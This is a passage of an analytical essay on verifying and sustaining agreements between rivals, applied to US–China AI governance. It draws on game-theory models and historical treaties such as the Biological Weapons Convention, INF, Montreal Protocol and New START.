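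These delays are in the model's units of time. If a discount rate of 3 corresponds to 10% a year, as in the earlier example, the delays are about 2.6 years at h = 0.6 and 18 years at h = 0.9. If profits, danger and impatience all ran ten times as fast, they would be about three months and 22 months. More patient firms can tolerate slower detection because they care more about the later years that a disaster would take away. For example, halving the discount rate to 1.5 raises L\* at h = 0.6 from 0.09 to 0.21.

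The model is probably too optimistic for rival states. Its firms agree about the danger, but rival states may not, and each is deterred from cheating by its own estimate. If one side thinks h is 0.9 and the other thinks it is 0.6, cheating by the less worried side has to be detected within 0.09 units of time, however worried the other side is. Real rivals may need to detect cheating even sooner, because no firm in the model can win outright, and the chance of doing so could make cheating more tempting.

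### Germs, missiles and refrigerants

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how long a violation can last when no one has the right to inspect. Britain's draft included on-site verification and a ban on research. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both. A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, some in the ministries of health and agriculture and others in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants stood ready to start making germ weapons if a major war seemed to be coming. Together they could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order.

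An accident nearly exposed the programme in 1979, when somebody at a military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter without replacing it and anthrax escaped into the surrounding area. Soviet reports gave 66 deaths, while witnesses spoke of about 105. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that the authorities blamed contaminated meat and that the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Western governments got much better evidence in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention came into force, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, lists him as the first major defector from the programme.

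The Soviet biological weapons programme continued after the United States and Britain learned of it. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British officials pressed Moscow to end it, but Gorbachev kept denying that it existed. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and agreed to allow access to the military laboratories, but the negotiations over access ended in 1996, and three laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. This case gives some support to the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint that Washington is slow to act on violations, since the United States signed a major nuclear treaty with Gorbachev in July 1991 while the programme continued.

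Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its own compliance. It had given up its germ weapons in 1969, but until mid-1971 an American double agent was telling Moscow that a secret programme continued. Soviet intelligence then searched for two decades but found no such programme. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the false messages had not caused the Soviet violation.

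The fourteen-year delay was survivable because the weapons were not decisive. The Soviet systems could reach Europe and China, but not the continental United States except for Alaska, and NATO still had its nuclear deterrent. Inspections might also have missed the programme. Iraq hid most of its biological weapons work from United Nations inspectors for years, until Saddam's son-in-law happened to defect.

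The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in silos, but these missiles were small, and their launchers could move at night. The United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but American officials withdrew the proposal after realising that Soviet inspectors would have the same right to enter American factories working on stealth technology and radar.

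The final treaty gave inspectors access to listed sites and let each side watch the gate of one of the other's missile factories around the clock. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted long-range missile, one stage of which looked much like a stage of a banned one. Inspectors could measure or scan what came out without learning how the permitted missile worked. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 while inspectors watched. Either side could still have hidden a few missiles, but both judged that a few would not matter much. Because the treaty banned the whole class, a single new missile seen anywhere would have proved a violation. The inspections ended in 2001, before the Russian missile tests that led to the treaty's collapse in 2019.

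CFC-11, a gas once common in refrigeration and insulating foam, destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol required all countries to stop producing it by 2010. Governments report their own production, but anyone can sample the air. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the American agency NOAA, reported that atmospheric CFC-11 was falling more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, which suggested that someone was making the gas again. The next year, scientists used readings from South Korea and Japan to trace between 40% and 60% of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

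Detection took about six years, which is far too long for a weapon that could decide a war but acceptable for damage that builds up over decades. Air sampling also revealed no secrets, so it raised none of the objections that stopped other inspections. But there were few stations downwind of other industrial regions, so scientists could not locate the rest of the increase.

### What outsiders can see of an AI project

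A large AI training run is easier to find than a germ laboratory. It takes thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and a great deal of electricity and cooling. But one data centre can serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, often with the same machines.

| What monitors examine | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
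| Chip inventories | Roughly how much computing power a country has | Unrecorded chips, and what the recorded ones do |
| Buildings and power supply | Where large data centres are, and how large | Whether they are training a model or serving customers |
| Operators' records | How a data centre has used its chips | Whether the records are complete and honest |
| Cryptographic reports from the chips | That a declared use matches the actual one | Whether the method would withstand a hostile state |

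Daley describes a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computation. Laboratories and data-centre operators would keep records that are hard to falsify, and a joint technical body would compare them with the chip inventories and ask for access when the two did not match. The agreement would require the two governments only to warn each other, not to limit their AI systems. Daley thinks even this would interest them only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent.

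The inspected state would worry about what such records reveal. Inventories and usage figures could show how quickly it can mobilise computing power for a crisis and which sites do national-security work. Stored records could also reveal more in a few years, when better AI can analyse them. Daley fears a cycle in which states restrict access to protect their secrets, opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand closer inspection, and closer inspection makes the fear of spying worse.

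An agreed limit on computation also becomes less restrictive as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubled every year, after three years a developer could stay under the limit while training a system that would once have required eight times as much computation as the limit allows. Developers could also cheat by splitting a training run across several companies or countries. Systems that spend longer reasoning about each question can gain abilities without a new training run.

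In August 2026 most of this was still untested against an opponent with the resources of a great power. Researchers had shown how to measure and reduce what monitoring reveals, but only in six narrow tasks, and Daley calls it conjecture that the same could work for a whole treaty with a hostile state. Seismologists spent two decades testing methods that governments later built into the nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996. Daley wants companies and governments to start similar trials now, in much shorter cycles, before either country has a negotiating position to defend.

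The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 would not verify anything. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American public broadcaster, that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. The next talks are due in November. A government could report some accidents honestly and still conceal one that would expose a banned project, as Soviet officials did after Sverdlovsk.

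Hidden internal models lengthen the detection lag even if outsiders can count every chip. With g at one half, a company that races in secret for a year before deploying anything gains a six-month lead, which Aschenbrenner thinks might decide the contest. The lead could be larger in practice, because Fudenberg and Koh assume in their model that an undeployed system is useless, while a real one may already be helping to build its successor. They suggest that developers commit to revealing internal progress, for instance to embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposed. This is easier to arrange between American companies than between the United States and China, where officials would have to let a rival's experts, or people they might suspect of working for a rival, into some of their most sensitive laboratories.

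Timing matters more for AI than it did for missiles or refrigerants. Inspectors could watch a missile being destroyed, and China could shut down factories making CFC-11. But once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the model to other machines within hours, and closing the original data centre no longer helps. Monitors would therefore have to catch a banned training run while it was under way, and the other government would have to be ready to act within weeks.

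## When joint action leaves every side better off in several ways

A state that profits from an agreement has less reason to cheat, so its rival can accept weaker monitoring. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, secret work has a 5% chance of succeeding each month. Doubling the surplus from the deal cuts the monthly chance of detection that monitors need from 21% to about 8%.

Negotiators can increase the total gains from an agreement by looking beyond the shared danger. A joint measure may protect both sides from a catastrophe and also save them money, reduce the military threat each faces from the other, or raise their standing with other countries. A measure that did all this for both would be a Pareto improvement however they weighed the benefits. More often a government gains in one respect and loses in another, as when inspections make it safer but expose its secrets.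 Two governments may weigh such gains and losses differently, which can make a bargain possible.

### Joining two measures that fail alone

Suppose state A could lift trade restrictions that hurt B, and B could open its laboratories to inspectors, which would reassure A. Each measure leaves the side that takes it worse off by 2 and the other side better off by 5.

| Measure | Gain to A | Gain to B |
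|---|---|---|
| A lifts trade restrictions | −2 | +5 |
| B admits inspectors | +5 | −2 |
| Both together | +3 | +3 |

A would refuse the first measure by itself and B would refuse the second, but each would accept both together. This is issue linkage, which combines separate issues in one bargain so that each side's gain on one makes up for its loss on another.

Even with linkage, each side is tempted to cheat. Once A has lifted its restrictions, B has gained 5 and would lose 2 by admitting the inspectors. The exchange is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 5, R is 3, P is 0 and S is −2. If it happens only once, each side does better by cheating. If the two sides renew it every year, the grim-trigger condition given earlier is δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4, which even fairly impatient governments can meet.

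Each side may also dislike its rival's gains. Suppose it values a deal at its own gain minus k times the rival's. The even package is then worth 3 − 3k to each side, which is positive for any k below 1. If the terms instead give A 4 and B 2, the total is the same, but B values the package at 2 − 4k and refuses once k passes 1/2. A could make the deal acceptable to B again by paying B 1, which restores the even split.

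Grieco's own formula, which Lieshout reproduces, subtracts k times the gap between the two gains rather than k times the rival's whole gain. Under this formula, a state accepts an even package however large k is, and B accepts the uneven one as long as k is below 1. Lieshout points out that a state can accept deals under the formula that Grieco's general statement rules out. If a state gets 25, its partner gets 60 and k is 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts even though its partner gains more.

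### When a rival's gain matters

Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies. According to *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, Knowt's study notes on his work, he expected it to be lower between long-standing allies with a common enemy, and higher for a state in decline or when the partner could easily turn its gains into military strength. He tested this on the 1970s trade codes between the United States and the European Community. The Europeans gained a good deal from the codes on government purchasing and technical standards, but they resisted going further because they thought the Americans would gain more.

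If Grieco is right about military strength, k, the weight a state puts on its rival's gains, can differ from one part of a package to another. Suppose a measure gives a state 2 and its rival 4. If the gains are in public health and k is 0.1, the state values the measure at 2 − 0.1 × 4 = 1.6. If they are in missile guidance and k is 0.8, it values the measure at 2 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2.

Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) attributes this concern to the constraints states face rather than their preferences. A state that cares only about its own welfare may still refuse a deal because its rival could use the larger gain to attack it. The same state can accept the deal if war would do the rival too much harm. On this view, k is high between two nuclear powers only for gains that might let one of them escape the other's deterrent.

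Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but argued that they matter much less when more states are involved. Suppose a state values a deal at its own gain minus k times its rivals' average gain. With one rival, it refuses the package that gives the rival 4 and itself 2 if k is above 1/2. If there is a second rival that gains nothing, the rivals' average gain is 2, and the state accepts for any k below 1. Refusing would not improve its position against the second rival.

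Snidal added that relative gains matter much less if the game was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Their effect depends on the size of the payoffs. The stag hunt in the first section became a prisoner's dilemma once k passed 1/4. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs for superintelligence, 10 for mutual restraint and 2 for racing alone, the game stays a stag hunt until k reaches 0.8.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal continued the argument in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. He thought Powell's model was constructive but said it left out other reasons for caring about relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of relative-gains concerns shrinks as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disliked. That result offers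 limited reassurance about AI, because two countries, the United States and China, dominate the contest. Powell's account is more useful there, because it implies that negotiators should look for gains that neither side could use against the other.

### A much larger pie

Drexler thinks rivals would have less reason to fight over shares if they expected the total to grow enormously. He calls a future "Paretotopian" if a wide range of people would strongly prefer it to the present and almost nobody would be worse off. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* starts with two parties dividing a fixed total of 1, so any gain for one is a loss for the other.

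Suppose two rivals each hold 0.5 units of resources, and the total then grows by 50%, to 1.5. An equal split gives each of them 0.75. If one takes 90%, it gets 1.35 and the other gets 0.15, down from 0.5. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, the same 90% split gives them 900 and 100, so even the party with the smaller share has 200 times what it started with.

Drexler assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm. The table applies this to his figures, counting each tenfold increase in a party's holdings as one unit of value. The last column gives the chance of failure above which a party should settle for an equal share, if a failed grab leaves both parties with what they have today.

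| Growth in total | Equal share | Taking 90% | Left with 10% | Chance of failure that makes sharing better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.43 | −0.52 | 59% |
| Thousandfold | 3.00 | 3.26 | 2.30 | 8% |

This supports Drexler's claim that greed would not be worth the risk, because the equal share becomes too valuable to gamble with. The temptation to take more is still just as large. Taking 90% instead of half adds about a quarter of a unit in both rows, because 90% is always 1.8 times 50%. Drexler adds in a note that the logarithm probably overstates the temptation, since most people would care more about doubling an ordinary income than doubling a vast fortune.

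His argument also requires leaders to treat the growth as a single decision. At the historical rate of about 3.5% a year, an economy takes about 12 years to grow by half and 200 years to grow a thousandfold. Leaders who fought over each step would always face the situation in the first row of the table. In a 2018 talk, Drexler said he expected AI to fit the whole expansion into the period governments plan for, but that serious policy discussion could not yet assume this. He wanted unofficial experts to draft agreements in advance, for use once events had discredited the old assumptions.

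Growth does much less for a government that wants to stay ahead. If each side subtracts k times its rival's gain from its own, with both measured on the same logarithmic scale, the 8% in the table rises to 29% when k is 1/2 and to 75% when k is 0.9. Drexler hopes that people who care about status will be content if everyone becomes richer and the ranking stays the same. That might satisfy whoever is at the top, but a rising power may want the ranking to change.

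Disputes over territory, such as Taiwan, are even harder to resolve because growth does not create more territory. The states that claim the waters of the South China Sea care about sovereignty and the movement of warships as well as resources. Drexler said in his talk that fighting over the resources there would look absurd in a future of great abundance, but abundance would not settle the disputes over sovereignty or warships.

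A state may also reject a small share out of fear. It might be 200 times richer than today and still fear a neighbour with nine times its resources. Drexler replies that unequal wealth need not threaten anyone if defensive systems are good enough. His case depends on this claim, but he leaves the proof for elsewhere and says the question needs more study.

### Smallpox, uranium and the ozone layer

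Even without a thousandfold increase in wealth, rivals have sometimes made bargains that benefited both sides in several ways. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization eradicate smallpox. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, directed the intensified campaign that began in 1967, when the disease still killed about two million people a year. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States contributed money, vaccine and staff. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

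The campaign cost about $300 million from 1967 onwards, and the countries where the disease was still common paid roughly two-thirds of it. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and other precautions against a disease it no longer had. The Soviet Union, which had just returned to the organisation after years of absence, also gained standing from its proposal. Neither superpower could use the other's savings against it, so k was close to zero for most of the benefits. The exception was military, because ending routine vaccination left people more vulnerable to the smallpox weapons the Soviet Union was secretly developing.

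Russia and the United States gained different things from the Megatons to Megawatts deal. In 1993, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads and sell it to the United States as fuel for power stations. That was enough uranium for about 20,000 warheads, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013. Russia earned about $17 billion, starting when its nuclear industry was badly short of money. The fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity, and the United States no longer had to fear that somebody would steal that uranium or sell it to a third country.

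The deal posed little military risk to Russia because it was already retiring these warheads and kept thousands of others. The two countries also exchanged uranium for money in instalments over twenty years, so neither had much to gain by taking one delivery or payment and walking away. American monitors checked the dilution at the Russian plants. Commercial disputes interrupted deliveries in the late 1990s, but the two sides resumed them because both still wanted the rest of the deal. These favourable conditions make the deal a weak guide to whether a state would give up weapons it still needed.

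The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had to satisfy many more countries. It initially required rich countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying gases by the end of the century, and gave developing countries ten more years. One clause let the Soviet Union finish factories already in its five-year plan. Members also agreed not to buy these gases from countries outside the treaty, which made it costly to stay out.

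For the United States, cutting these gases was close to a game of harmony. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. It estimated benefits of nearly $1.4 trillion even if the United States made the cuts alone. These estimates depend heavily on the value placed on a life, but benefits one-fiftieth as large would still exceed the costs.

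China and India had less to gain, because they were poorer and wanted cheap refrigerators. In 1990 the members set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. They gave it $160 million for the first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. As in the worked example, the money covered a loss that China and India would otherwise have refused to bear. Some cheating still occurred, including the later production of CFC-11 in eastern China.

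The same gases also warm the climate. Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in 2007 that by 2010 the protocol would be preventing emissions equivalent to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five or six times the reduction that the 1997 Kyoto climate treaty aimed for in its first period. Governments had signed the ozone treaty to protect the ozone layer, so the climate benefit was largely a bonus. Some of the replacement gases were also strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to reduce them under the same treaty.

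### Evidence from alliance talks

Successful cases alone cannot show how often linkage helps, because governments may also have linked issues in many talks that failed. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) collected data on both failed and successful negotiations for military alliances, and compared talks in which somebody offered trade concessions with otherwise similar talks in which nobody did. Such offers substantially raised the chance of agreement between 1860 and 1945. Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, estimates the increase at 36 percentage points, enough to raise a 40% chance of agreement to 76%.

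The dissertation also examines whether linkage makes states keep their promises. It studies buffer states, which lie between two countries that have recently fought, because their allies have the most reason to abandon them. When a buffer state's alliances included trade provisions, enemies invaded and occupied it less often, and its allies broke the alliance terms less often.

But *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) found no positive effect of trade offers between 1815 and 1859. One possible reason is that trade treaties spread across Europe only after Britain and France signed theirs in 1860, so earlier offers may have been worth less or harder to believe. Matching also cannot rule out that governments offered trade when they already expected to agree. And states that negotiate an alliance usually fear a third party more than each other, so k is probably lower between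 them than between two rivals that share only a danger.

### When to keep issues apart

Linking issues also changes the consequences of cheating. Suppose a state that cheats on a trade agreement gains 1 at once and loses 2 in every later year, while a state that cheats on a limit to dangerous research gains 3 at once and loses 1 in every later year. With a discount factor of δ = 0.6, the present value of all the later losses is 1.5 times the yearly loss.

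| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Later losses | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade alone | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Research limit alone | 3 | 1.5 | No |
| Both, linked | 4 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Both, if the research temptation rises to 4 | 5 | 4.5 | No |

In the third row, the threat of losing valuable trade also protects the research limit, which *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* describes as reallocating slack enforcement power. In the last row, the research limit causes the collapse of a trade agreement that would have survived on its own. *Linkage Politics* adds that such a breakdown can spread between domestic and international bargains, so a broken promise at home may end cooperation abroad.

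Linking two issues helps more if they are substitutes, like two sources of fuel, because a state can manage without one but suffers badly if it loses both. It helps less if they are complements, like a lock and its key, because losing one already makes the other nearly useless, so the threat to withdraw both adds little. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (2001) likewise finds no general rule. Requiring countries to settle trade and pollution together can make cooperation easier, make it harder, or change nothing.

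Disputes from outside a bargain can also break it. If each of three linked issues has an independent 10% chance of causing a serious quarrel in any year, the chance of a year without one is 0.9³, or about 73%.

Climate cooperation between the United States and China was vulnerable in this way. In 2021 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. When Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China responded by suspending climate talks and cooperation on drugs and crime, and by cancelling several military meetings. Neither country had changed its position on climate change, and together they produced more than 40% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. The talks resumed only after Presidents Xi and Biden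 met that November.

The suspension was a poor way to protect China's interests in Taiwan, because the visit had already taken place and China gave up something it also valued. It may still have made a threat about future visits more believable, which is why governments are tempted to use shared projects this way.

In September 2026 a Chinese scholar proposed the opposite approach for AI. Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research body linked to China's Ministry of State Security. According to 최's Korean news report *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, Liu wants China and the United States to keep a minimum system for managing AI risks even if their technology contest becomes fiercer. They would first agree on what counts as dangerous autonomy or a security incident, and on when a developer should slow or stop training. They would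 not need to adopt the same industrial policy or share their models' inner workings.

Liu would rather have a system that adjusts to changing risks than fixed red lines, because the technology moves too fast for a clear boundary. He also wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, since many of their best models are closed to outsiders, and he wants mature safety tools to become public goods. Meeting these requests would give China some of what it wants without a bargain over chips. After the Beijing summit earlier in the year, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University similarly suggested in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* that leaving exports of advanced chips to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere for AI talks.

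Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* notes that Washington has also debated whether it can discuss AI safety separately from the contest for leadership. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggests that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when tension rises if it protects sensitive information. But separate talks can survive a quarrel over Taiwan only if both leaders choose to continue them.

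The successful bargains suggest when linking is worth the risk. In each, the parties expected to be better off overall and received much of the benefit as health, fuel or money, which a partner could not easily turn into a weapon. When one side stood to lose, as China and India did over refrigerants, other parties compensated it. Russia and the United States could each stop trading uranium for money if the other did. None of the bargains required settling a territorial dispute.

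Trading advanced chips for inspections would be the obvious linked bargain between the United States and China, because each wants something the other could give, but it meets these conditions only in part. Chips can train military systems as well as commercial ones, so k would be high for the United States, which could not take the chips back after a quarrel. Delivering them in yearly instalments, as Russia delivered its uranium, would limit the loss from a broken promise. Liu's approach avoids this difficulty, but it also removes the most valuable thing the United States could offer for inspections. Talks under that approach are more likely to produce shared definitions and incident reports than limits on either country's most advanced projects.

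## How long agreements between rivals have lasted under pressure

A government that makes a bargain with a rival also has to judge how long the bargain will last. Scholars have counted how often states keep their promises, but mostly in alliances or treaties with many members. Major bargains between rivals are too few for useful statistics, so the evidence on them comes from studying what happened to each one when a party wanted to leave.

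### Promises to allies

The first statistical studies of alliances, in the 1980s, measured only how often states joined their allies in war, which was about a quarter of the time. But many alliances require less than that, such as neutrality, or apply only to certain kinds of attack. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, therefore compared states' actions with what each treaty required, and counted only the wars that triggered its terms. On this basis, allies kept their commitments 74.5% of the time between 1816 and 1944.

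Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) extended the period to 2003, and the share of alliance commitments honoured in war fell to 50%. For defence pacts alone it was 41%. Storm's *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023) breaks their data down by period. Its figures imply that allies honoured 36 of the 59 defence commitments tested by war before 1945, but only 6 of the 43 tested afterwards.

Storm thinks the method exaggerates the decline. It counts an ally as keeping its promise only if the ally joined the war and either committed at least 1,000 troops or suffered at least 100 battle deaths. In 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan, American warships escorted Taiwanese supply convoys and the islands held out, yet the data count this as a broken American promise. They count two more in the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, because the United States had promised to defend both countries.

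War also tends to test the weaker alliances, since a believable promise of help deters attack. By Storm's count, war tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 and only 19% of those active between 1945 and 2003. NATO is not among the tested cases. The political scientists Nieman and Gibler similarly argue that alliances in peaceful regions rarely break because nobody calls on them. A newer recount, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimates that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but attributes this to a few closely related cases.

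Allies probably keep their promises more often than not, but they share an enemy, which makes them a more favourable case than two rivals.

### Leaving treaties and organisations

States seldom leave multilateral treaties. Between 1945 and 2004 they ratified such treaties 32,021 times and withdrew 1,547 times. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 had lost a member through withdrawal. States withdraw from bilateral treaties much more often, and each withdrawal ends the treaty.

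Exits from international organisations are rarer still. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, and find no recent increase. They see withdrawal mainly as a way to bargain. States carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave, and about half of those that leave come back. In 2018, for example, President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, but the country stayed after obtaining lower costs.

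Averaging obscures two clusters of withdrawals. In 1935–40, the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization, and in 1949–52, the Soviet Union and its allies left several global bodies. These periods matter most here because rivals abandoned shared institutions just as the danger of war between them was growing.

A treaty can also keep its members and achieve nothing. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises their review of 224 studies, which pooled results from the 82 best. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while most others did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to help. These results are averages, though, and some environmental treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, have done far better.

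### When compliance proves little

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states usually comply with treaties because they usually promise what they would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it made states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state gains by cheating, and the stronger the threat of punishment has to be.

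The grim-trigger condition from earlier can illustrate this. Suppose each of two states restrains itself by an amount x, which costs it x² and gives the other side 4x. Then R is 4x − x², T is 4x and P is 0, so δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) becomes

δ ≥ x²/4x = x/4.

Both states would do best at x = 2, where each gains 4, but they can sustain that only if δ is at least 0.5. If δ is 0.1, the deepest treaty they can keep has x = 0.4 and is worth 1.44 to each. They might keep it for fifty years without a violation, and an observer who counted violations would consider it a great success.

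A treaty can also look effective because of which countries join it. Only North Korea has left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS. But a country that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up nothing by joining. Suppose 60 countries each have a 1% chance of seeking nuclear weapons in any year, and 40 others each have a 10% chance. If only the first 60 join, a non-member will be ten times as likely as a member to seek nuclear weapons in any year, even if the treaty has no effect.

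Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to account for differences between countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and those that don't. They estimated how likely each country was to join in each year, then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. They estimated the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. If those rates stayed constant, the chance of pursuing them at some point in ten years would be about 50% for a non-member and 11% for a member.

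Earlier findings were less clear. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that only 6 of 13 studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the rest found mixed evidence or no link. It calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the best attempt so far but warns that no one can fully measure how much a government wants the bomb, because governments that want it will hide it. Hidden differences in how much governments want the bomb would have to be quite large to reverse Fuhrmann and Lupu's result.

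Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accept in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that selection bias is a problem, but argue that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them later. The NPT may well have done both. The treaty is less useful as evidence about rivals, because the United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted much of it, were mainly limiting other countries' weapons.

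### Battleships, 1922–36

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the battleships of the strongest powers. Britain and the United States could keep about 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships and, with a few exceptions, built no new battleships for years. Britain, Japan and the United States had all been planning large new ones, so the treaty required them to change their plans substantially, although Congress had been losing enthusiasm for funding the American ships.

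The competition moved to cruisers. The treaty capped the size of each cruiser at 10,000 tons but didn't limit how many a navy could have. Negotiators failed to agree on a limit at a conference in 1927. In London in 1930, Britain, Japan and the United States accepted limits on their totals of cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

Many Japanese naval officers were furious that their government had settled for about 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers when they had wanted 70%. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds in 1931. The armed forces gained influence over the governments that followed. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Britain, France and the United States kept some limits on the size of ships but loosened them in 1938.

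The rapid technological change that Aschenbrenner blames did cause trouble, but the treaty covered aircraft carriers, the most important new ship of the period, and lasted nearly fifteen years. It ended because Japan would no longer accept a lower rank.

Japan had cheated in small ways by building several cruisers over the limit, but it left the treaty openly, so its rivals had time to react. The United States had let its fleet fall well below what the treaty allowed and began to rebuild in 1934. In 1940 Congress authorised expanding the fleet by about 70%, which Japan could not match.

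### Three nuclear treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two small missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one, so that neither could expect to block the other's retaliation. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for such agreements (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that President Nixon pursued more than one in this treaty. That may have helped the treaty survive, because American leaders who did not care about one purpose could still support it for another.

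The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived both a Soviet violation and an American dispute over its meaning. In 1983 American intelligence found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty forbade it. The Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989 and then agreed to dismantle the radar. President Reagan wanted to build missile defences in space, and his officials claimed that the treaty allowed them to test such systems. Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the traditional interpretation.

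The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when its relations with Russia were unusually good. President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran, which had never been parties to the treaty. President Putin called the decision a mistake but signed a new treaty on nuclear reductions three weeks before the withdrawal took effect. But Russia abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. In 2018 Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons and described them as a response to the American withdrawal, so the full consequences of leaving may have taken sixteen years to appear.

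The INF Treaty, whose inspections ended in 2001, failed because of a breach. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned missiles. China, which had not signed the treaty, had by then built a large force of missiles in the banned ranges, and some American officials wanted to match it. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a previously banned type of missile the same month. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first but dropped that promise in August 2025.

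The United States withdrew five years after the accusation, which fits the National Institute for Public Policy's complaint that American responses are slow. Waiting was also fairly low-risk, because the new missile threatened Europe but could not disarm the United States.

New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and in 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years with two days to spare. Its monitoring failed before its limits did:

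- In March 2020 both sides stopped inspections because of the pandemic, and they never resumed them.
- In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits.
- American officials later reported that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during parts of 2024.
- In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same.

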